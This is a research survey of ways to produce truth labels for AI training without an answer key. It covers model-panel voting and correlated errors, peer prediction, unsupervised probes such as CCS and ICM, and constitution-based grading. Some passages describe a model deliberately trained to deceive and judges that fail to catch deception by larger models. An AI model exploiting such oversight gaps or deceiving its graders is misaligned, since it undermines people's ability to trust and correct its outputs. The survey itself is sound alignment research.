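Taking more votes from one model does not correct an error that the model usually makes. A developer can instead ask several models from different companies and use the majority's answer as the label. If each model gets different questions wrong, the models that answer correctly can outvote the one that does not. But voting does not remove errors that the models share, so a panel is less useful the more their errors overlap.

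### How many independent voters a panel contains

Suppose that n voters each estimate a quantity, that their errors all have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and that the errors of any two voters have correlation r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent voters would have a variance of σ²/n, so the panel is only as precise as

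n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. If r is 0, every voter counts fully, and if r is 1, the whole panel counts as one. However large the panel grows, this effective number never exceeds 1/r. The formula is exact for averages and a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured r for three older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. At r = 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent voters, and a hundred would count as only 1.3.

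Spiro cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. At r = 0.2, three people count as about 2.1 independent voters and a hundred as 4.8. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and models, because the human figures come from other questions. Forecasting errors can also correlate without any shared misjudgement. If two forecasters both sensibly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.7.

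Some of the correlation came from misjudgement, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT's release, the site's human crowd had a similar pattern of errors across five topics, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human text. Five topics are too few to establish this, but if Spiro is right, a panel of models will tend to repeat common human errors.

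### Five ways of counting the votes

A more sophisticated voting rule might still find the truth among correlated votes. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested this with five open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Each model answered every question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question. All the questions had two possible answers. There were 100 each from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set about events after the models' training data ended, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The researchers compared five rules:

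- Majority vote counts all answers equally.
- Highest confidence picks the answer that came with the highest stated confidence.
- Confidence-weighted voting gives confident answers more weight.
- Prediction-weighted voting gives more weight to answers that the voter expected to be popular.
- Surprisingly Popular picks the answer that receives more votes than the voters predicted.

The last rule can overturn a majority. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Eighty per cent of voters say yes and predict that 95% of all voters will say the same. The other 20% know the right answer but expect 80% to get it wrong. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins. The rule therefore depends on a minority that knows the right answer and expects most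 others to get it wrong.

None of the five rules reliably beat a single answer, whether the votes came from one model or from all five. The table shows the accuracy when all the votes came from the largest model, Qwen3 235B.

| Questions | Single answer | Majority | Highest confidence | Confidence-weighted | Prediction-weighted | Surprisingly Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 69.9% | 69.9% | 68.7% | 71.2% | 66.9% | 72.1% |
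| Com2Sense | 75.6% | 77.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% | 69.0% | 75.3% |
| Future events | 51.8% | 52.1% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 48.9% | 52.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.4% | 20.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 22.8% | 25.4% |

The voting results have margins of error of roughly 8 to 14 points, so the test could have missed a gain of a few points. On Com2Sense, majority voting was 23 to 24 points less accurate than single answers for three of the other models. Such similar losses may point to a problem in how the answers were counted.

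On future events, every voting rule scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that voting cannot create knowledge that no voter has. Independent random guesses would have scored the same, so the result does not show that the models shared mistakes.

The exam questions are better evidence of shared mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report 5.7% accuracy (2 of 35 questions), apparently for the pooled vote. The exam's developers had kept only questions that leading models of the time failed. The five models tested came out later, so their low score means they repeated many of the earlier models' mistakes. The Surprisingly Popular rule got about 20% right, still far below guessing. The models predicted one another's votes well, but the panel lacked the informed minority that the rule needs.

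The final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. It concludes that polling "usually" does not make answers more truthful, whereas the preprint said that it cannot. It also suggests treating agreement as a possible sign that a question needs checking.

Models can agree even when a question has no correct answer. In a control experiment, the researchers generated 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told models to choose A, B, C or D after reading each one. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa corrects for each model's preference for certain letters, so these models must have reacted to the same features of the strings. The experiment does not show how much of their agreement on factual questions arises this way.

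### Why capable models share more mistakes

Two papers from 2025 measured shared mistakes across many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random mistakes would have matched 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random mistakes.

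On both leaderboards, more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after adjusting for whether the models came from the same company. On the first, when two models from different companies are both wrong, the regression predicts that they will pick the same option 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% if each is one standard deviation below. Sharing a company added only about 2 points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture added 7 to 8 points, more than a standard deviation of accuracy did, so choosing unrelated models can help somewhat.

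Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions, including those that models got right. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are correct, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models agree if each draws its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. c_exp is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies as these two, whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on questions with four options. Then c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653. If c_obs is 0.75, κₚ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 would mean the models agree no more than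 independent models would.

By this measure, too, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge answers by 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore leave much of the bias in place. In another experiment, the researchers trained the stronger model in each of 12 pairs on the weaker model's labels. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more, which suggests that developers should choose a labeler partly for how its mistakes differ from those of the model being trained.

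Overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures could all lead models to make the same mistakes. Another, less worrying explanation for the trend is that models lose their scattered mistakes as they improve, and the mistakes that remain include those on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. Two models that both give the true answer to a question with a faulty key count as sharing a mistake. Researchers have found many faulty keys in MMLU, the exam behind the first leaderboard. Neither measure can distinguish these cases from real misconceptions.

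Models also give the same wrong answers to questions without answer options, where tempting options cannot be the cause. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at mathematics problems where models had to write their own answers. On 53% of the problems that several models got wrong, those models gave the same wrong answer.

### When models agree with one another more than with people

Many training labels require judgement, and current models can share a bias in those labels too. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 excerpts from 100 mathematics tutoring sessions and asked why each pupil had gone wrong. The possible labels included "conceptual gap", "procedural slip" and, for excerpts with too little information, "not applicable". Two researchers labeled the same excerpts separately and then settled their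 disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

| Comparison | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.76–0.78 |
| One model and the final human labels | 0.52–0.60 |
| Majority of the three models and the final human labels | 0.57 |
| The two researchers before discussion | 0.59 |

The majority vote was no closer to the human labels than the best single model, because the models tended to err in the same direction. Whatever the right label was, the wrong label they chose most often was "conceptual gap". The researchers judged 21 excerpts to have too little information for a diagnosis, but each model did so for only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, the pupil's reply broke off mid-calculation, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

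The human labels are also uncertain, since the researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts. Some of the models' labels may have been better. But a developer who saw only the agreement among models would have concluded that their labels were reliable, and a model trained on those labels would learn to diagnose misunderstandings without evidence.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a report from the fact-checking company Lenz, found much less agreement. Five leading models with web search rated 997 claims submitted by users as True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. All five gave the same verdict on 37% of the claims. On 23%, at least two verdicts were two or more categories apart, and on 3%, one model's verdict was True and another's was False.

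Lenz may have a commercial interest in showing that a single model is not a dependable fact-checker, but the result is plausible. Much of the disagreement was a matter of degree, since on 40% of the claims the verdicts differed by only one category. The models may also have found different web pages. The study had no answer key, so it does not show how many of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Frequent disagreement is compatible with shared mistakes because the two can occur on different claims. Suppose three models judge 1,000 claims as true or false. On 900 ordinary claims, each model errs independently 10% of the time. The other 100 claims are popular myths, and all three models believe them. The models then disagree on about 243 claims, which might suggest a healthy variety of opinion. The vote removes most of the scattered errors but none of the shared ones:

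| | One model | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 90 | 25 |
| Shared errors | 100 | 100 |
| Shared errors as a proportion of all errors | 53% | 80% |

The majority's labels are more accurate overall, but their remaining errors are more systematic and so easier for a student model to learn. Sending the 243 claims on which the models' labels differed to human experts would remove nearly all the scattered errors, but it would not correct the 100 myths, because every model gave those the same label.

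Letting the models discuss a claim before voting could make matters worse. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from another model, and then simulated populations of 10,000. The simulated populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

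### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Peer prediction is a way to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several participants answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give its answer, first without and then with the answer of another participant (the source). The source earns points if its answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Its total score is

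S(s) = Σₜ Σⱼ [log Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pⱼ(Aₜ)]

where Aₛ is the source's answer, Aₜ is the target's answer, and Pⱼ is the probability given by expert j. The sum covers all targets and experts.

For example, if the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% at first and 50% after reading the source's answer, the source earns log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 points. If the probability falls from 20% to 10%, the source loses 0.69 points.

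The source can earn points even when its answer differs from the target's. A correct solution to a tricky problem, for example, may help the expert guess which mistake another model will make. Repeating an answer the expert already expected earns very little, since a rise from 95% to 97% is worth only 0.02 points. This is the main difference from rewarding agreement with the majority.

Two theorems support the method. The first assumes that all participants and experts hold the same beliefs about how likely each combination of personal answers is. If the others report their personal answers honestly, no participant can then raise its expected score by reporting something else, and no other stable set of strategies gives anyone a higher expected score. The second theorem allows these beliefs to differ within limits. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy if there are enough participants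 and experts from the same population. Neither theorem covers participants that coordinate their lies.

In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy without an answer key. Four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a collection of about 37,000. The expert was SmolLM 135M, which is about 60 times smaller. The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. Training on an ordinary judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge was Mistral 7B.

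An expert this small can be useful because it does not have to decide which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert depends more on the source's answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a misleading one harms it more. An ordinary judge has to rely on its own knowledge, and judges did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size.

However, three of the four participants were honest copies of the original model, so the training restored what that model had known before rather than adding knowledge from the expert. The same training had little effect on models that had not first learned to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can make a deceptive model honest again and restore the accuracy it had before it learned to deceive.

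The result also depended on how many participants were honest. With Mistral 7B as the expert, honest answers scored higher when one of four participants was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With the smaller SmolLM 360M, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

### A falsehood that every participant believes

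The guarantee does not cover shared misconceptions, because it defines an honest answer as the participant's own answer, whether or not it is true. If every participant believes that Napoleon was unusually short, the honest strategy is for all of them to say so.

The scoring rule does not reward the correct answer in this case either. When participants are honest, a source's expected score depends on the mutual information between its answer and the others', meaning how much one answer reveals about another. If the expert is already certain that everyone will say "short", no answer can improve the prediction of what the others will say, so every answer scores zero.

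If the expert is less certain, the rule can favour the myth. Suppose it expects any participant to say "short" with a probability of 90%. This rises to 95% if another participant says "short" and falls to 45% if another says "average height". Three participants now repeat the myth and a fourth gives the correct answer:

| Source's answer | Points from targets who say "short" | Points from the target who says "average height" | Total |
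|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 2 × log(0.95/0.90) = 0.11 | log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 | −0.59 |
| "Average height" | 3 × log(0.45/0.90) = −2.08 | None | −2.08 |

The correct answer has the lowest score, so a developer who paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones would train the student to prefer the myth. The theorem still holds because it concerns a participant's expected score before anyone knows the others' answers. Under these beliefs, a participant whose answer is that Napoleon was of average height should expect another to agree 55% of the time, and reporting that answer raises its score on average. It scores poorly on this question because the others all share the mistake.

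Qiu and colleagues' results by subject fit this concern, although they did not test popular myths. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Adding one participant that has looked up the facts may not help, because the rule can penalise its answer while the others repeat the myth.

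## Truth labels drawn from a model's internal consistency

Voting and peer prediction both rely on models' answers, but a model that has learned the truth may still repeat a falsehood because it learned to write by imitating people. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed looking for the truth inside the model. They reasoned that a model probably represents what is true, since this helps it predict text, and that truth obeys logical rules, such as the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. A developer could then search inside the model for labels that obey the same rules, without anyone supplying the answers.

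### Searching a model's activations

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. A small classifier, called a probe, converts the activations for the two texts into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

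[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 produce a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 produce 0.05.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

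The loss does not change if p⁺ and p⁻ swap places on every question, so it cannot determine which side is true. Burns and colleagues used the answer key to choose the better direction.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve the minimum loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe that answered "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to the rest would be perfectly consistent and confident.

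The probe tends to find whichever property is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. When they added a random opinion from Alice, a character the prompt described as an expert, the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, which is that the model should be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training as an assistant. For each example xᵢ in a labeled set D, the base model reads all the other examples with their labels and gives a probability to the label yᵢ. The sum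 of the logarithms is the set's mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labeled examples)

If the labels all follow one concept that the model has learned, it can work out the concept from the other examples and predict the missing label. But labeling everything "true" is also very predictable, so the full score subtracts the number of contradictions, I(D):

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

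An invented example with four claims shows how this works:

1. Napoleon was unusually short.
2. Napoleon was not unusually short.
3. People use only 10% of their brains.
4. People use more than 10% of their brains.

Exactly one claim in each pair is true. The table sets α to 1 and assumes, for simplicity, that the model gives all four labels in a set the same probability. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

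| Claims labeled true | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (the facts) | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 1 and 3 (the myths) | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −1.43 |
| 1 and 4, or 2 and 3 | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| All four | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |

ICM labels the facts true because this model connects the word "true" more strongly with the facts than with popular belief. The myths are just as free of contradictions, so logical consistency alone would not rule them out. If the model had learned the myth about Napoleon but not the one about brains, claims 1 and 4 would probably fit together best, and ICM would label the Napoleon myth true.

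The experiments normally began with α at 50, which makes contradictions almost free. In the example, labeling all four claims true would then win by −14.3 to −21.1. The search therefore has to repair contradictions directly. It cannot test every possible set of labels, so it builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
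3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent labels for the two examples involved and keeps the best-scoring combination.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T falls over time. This lets the search escape from bad early labels.

Developers can then fine-tune the base model on the finished labels or include them in a prompt as examples.

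### Results with no labels from people

Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on four tasks. The models marked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and answers to TruthfulQA as right or wrong. For Alpaca, a set of user requests, they chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The last task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy after training on different labels, with CCS for comparison.

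| Task | Answer key or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | Not tested |

ICM nearly matched the answer key on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and it beat crowdworkers' labels on Alpaca. Each Alpaca training label came from one person, while the test key was the majority view of four people, so ICM predicted common preferences better than individual labelers did. That result measures agreement with people rather than truth. The task of predicting bloggers' gender has a more reliable answer key, because the bloggers had reported their own gender. ICM reached about 80% accuracy on it, compared with 60% for five human annotators.

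Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) fails when the developer wants something the model has no reason to guess. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM's labels were no more accurate than chance.

The researchers also trained an assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which is related to the model being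 trained. On an outside benchmark, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. Mistakes that follow the model's own concept don't obscure it the way random mistakes do when a prompt has room for only a limited number of examples. But labels with these mistakes also do nothing to correct errors the model would have made itself.

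### What parity on TruthfulQA proves

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an unsupervised score of 90.9% on TruthfulQA, but also reports that the consistency check for this dataset used the true labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if the answer key gave them the same label, and opposite labels otherwise. This weakens the score as evidence that a model can correct myths on its own.

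One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The check requires the model to label these all true or all false, so recognising one obvious mistake is enough to reject the others. The check probably explains only a small part of the score, because removing it made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse.

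The wording of TruthfulQA's answers also gives clues about which ones are labeled true. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that six surface features still predict 68.9% of the labels in the revised version. *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, an informal attempt to replicate ICM, reports that a model explained its labels largely by whether an answer sounded "nuanced" or "exaggerated". A search for coherent labels could therefore sort answers by tone instead of factual accuracy and still score well.

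Even without these clues, a high score would show only that the model has learned what experts say and can tell it apart from what the public often says. The answer key mostly follows expert consensus, and a base model has been trained on many articles in which experts correct popular myths. TruthfulQA has no questions on which the experts are wrong and the key is right, so it cannot show how ICM would handle such a question.

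Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. For a model trained only on their writings, claims about the aether would fit well with the rest of physics, so ICM would probably label them true.

A language model tends to apply present-day consensus even when it plays someone from the past. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as figures such as Darwin. They used probes to score false claims that people of the time had believed, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model spoke convincingly in character. But the claims scored 0.43 after training, well above ordinary falsehoods, so the probes may partly measure how often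 people have asserted something. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes could be tracking how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly concludes that such probes probably capture the overlap between accepted belief and fact.

### Why a simpler method works almost as well

To find out which parts of ICM produced its results, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a much simpler method, bootstrapping. The model labels some examples without help, and these labeled examples go into the prompt for the next batch. Two rounds of bootstrapping, with a consistency check but no search for mutual predictability, closed 83–100% of the gap between the model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy when prompted with correct labels. With fine-tuning, the figure was 91–99%.

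Even random labels closed 53–93% of the gap when the researchers used them as examples in a prompt. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with correct labels. A random label contains no information about which answers are right, so the example must have helped by showing the model the task and how to respond. Much of the accuracy therefore came from what the base model could already do, and the original comparison exaggerated the improvement. The prompts in the ICM study also ended with a stray space, which made the base models do worse.

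If these methods only bring out what a model has already learned, correct labels should outperform self-generated ones once there are enough for the model to learn something new. Shrivastava and colleagues found this when they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Correct labels raised accuracy by around 10 points, but self-generated labels did not improve it in most cases, and some training runs collapsed to between 50% and 55%.

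They did not test ICM itself on the larger sets, partly because it was slow and partly because they could not reproduce its published results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples, and a developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop labeling.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model gives them. Choosing the most coherent set differs from choosing the most common answer to each question. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the other 70% divide equally among the four combinations of two other sauces, with 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, even though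 each of the other sauces is more common on each food, at 35%. Choosing for coherence can therefore change a model's usual answer to one question if that answer fits badly with its answers to others.

According to their theory, the outside information is in the pretrained model, which learned from a vast amount of human text. Their main theorem shows that this model is the best starting point in a limited sense. Under certain assumptions, a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers.

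Qiu, Ismail and colleagues consider the objection that the most coherent set of answers might be a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such theories contradict the training text and so receive a low score. This is a good answer for fringe beliefs, but a much weaker one for a mistake that most of the training text shares, because correcting the mistake would make the answers less coherent with the rest of that text.

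Pursuing coherence for too long may also do harm. When Llama 3.2 1B revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Some of that peak is luck, since it is the best of 40 noisy results, but the researchers also saw answers become unnatural after many rounds.

### Stress tests with something more prominent than truth

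The datasets in these experiments were unusually favourable because they had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, clear answers, and no feature more prominent than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested prompting methods and probes on Llama 3.1 models, using bootstrapping instead of ICM, which is much slower.

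In the first test, the model saw two solutions to each GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and a misleading statement that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The damage apparently depends on how salient a feature is to the model, and a stated opinion is more salient than punctuation.

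A more realistic test used LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method's labels agreed more with the political labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, as they should. But nearly every method still sorted the statements by politics when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Only probes that combined many directions in the model's activations agreed more with the accuracy labels than with the political ones.

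If a developer used such labels for honesty training, the student model could learn to treat one political side's statements as true. A consistency check would not detect this, because labels that track political leaning would also be consistent with each other.

The balance of correct and incorrect solutions in the training set also mattered. On GSM8K, CCS did significantly worse when every solution was correct, as its design would suggest. Every text ending in "True" is then true and every text ending in "False" is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. By the same reasoning, CCS should also fail when every solution is wrong, but it did at least as well as with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. A developer who does not know the labels cannot know how balanced the data are.

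The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer, for example on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, wrong solutions low ones, and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from the mathematics:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

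G is the set of mathematics scores, P is the set of political scores, Var is the variance and μ is the mean. If both sets have the same mean and variance, the result is 50%. If the means are equal but the variance of the political scores is a quarter of the variance of the mathematics scores, the result is 80%.

No unsupervised method reached 60%, although some ranked a correct solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time. The methods were therefore about as confident on opinions as on arithmetic. CCS mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics. The researchers' later summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping came to mark all the politically liberal answers as correct. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related weakness. Probes trained only on true and false statements have no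 category for statements that are neither, and often confidently classify such statements as true or false.

The LIAR experiments and most of the mathematics experiments used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might follow the prompt better. Canavan and colleagues admit that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is artificial.

### Easy questions as a partial anchor

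Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they combined many probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. They weighted either 128 or 256 directions in the activations, in one version according to whether each direction agreed with the rest. The combined probe avoided sorting LIAR statements by politics when it used the directions along which the activations varied most. Combining probes did not prevent a similar failure on comments from news sites, where the methods confused sexually explicit comments with toxic ones.

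The other remedy brought in outside information through easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on questions that people can label reliably in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones. The easy questions were statements about which of two numbers is larger. One probe learned from these labels alone, and another combined them with the CCS loss. The researchers also used the easy questions to weight the directions in a combined probe. These versions sometimes did better, but none was reliable across the tests. On LIAR, the probe trained only on number comparisons still matched political leaning better than accuracy. It was also overconfident about political opinions.

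Easy labels rule out some wrong concepts. They can identify which direction of a probe means "true", which the CCS loss does not determine, and they would expose a probe that marked every second statement true. But they cannot separate truth from accepted belief if the two agree on every easy question. Experts, the public and the model all accept that 51 is larger than 15, so a probe that had learned "what experts say" would pass the test as easily as one that had learned truth.

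Developers also can't easily check how well the training carried over. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can measure generalization directly on a task whose results they cannot evaluate. A better set of easy questions would include well-documented myths, which separate truth from popular belief, and expert claims that later evidence overturned, which separate truth from expert opinion. The overturned claims would be a weaker test unless the evidence appeared after the model's training data ended, because otherwise the model has usually read the correction.

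## Honesty as a trained trait, graded by a model against a written standard

Developers can also train honesty as a general habit instead of labeling individual claims. They write a standard for how an honest assistant behaves, such as admitting uncertainty and correcting its mistakes, and a model rewards the answers that best fit it. A standard written by people adds information from outside the models, but that information is mostly about what the developer wants. It rarely includes the facts a labeler needs to decide whether a particular answer is true.

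### From a written principle to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the basic procedure in *Constitutional AI* in 2022. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of written principles, and trains on the rewritten versions. The second stage produces labels:

1. The model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A labeler model reads both answers and one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better.
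3. The labeler's probabilities for the two choices become the label. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the label is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75% in favour of A.
4. The labels train a reward model, which then supplies the student's reward.

When a label clearly favours one answer, the reward model learns by minimising

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_preferred))

where r is the score it gives an answer. This loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score and 0.13 if the preferred one leads by 2 points.

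The written principle is used only at step 2, so the reward model also learns from anything else that influenced the labeler's choices. In the 2022 study, the principles were mainly about harmful content, and people still provided the helpfulness labels.

A labeler may be unable to set aside its own beliefs even when prompted to. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues asked models to judge how persuasive an argument was, regardless of its conclusion. The models scored bare assertions that matched their trained beliefs higher than well-crafted arguments against those beliefs.

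### What Anthropic's standard asks a labeler to judge

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets the standard for the company's general-access models. Its honesty rules are stricter than ordinary manners, and Claude should not tell even a white lie about liking a gift. The rules also forbid misleading people with technically true statements or selective emphasis. They cover only sincere assertions, so Claude may still write a persuasive essay or play a role.

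The constitution defines "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true, which is usually called sincerity. A labeler closely related to the student probably has similar beliefs, so it may detect when an answer departs from what the student believes. This similarity is a drawback when the shared belief is false. A labeler that believes Napoleon was unusually short, for example, will probably rate "he was of about average height" as the less honest answer.

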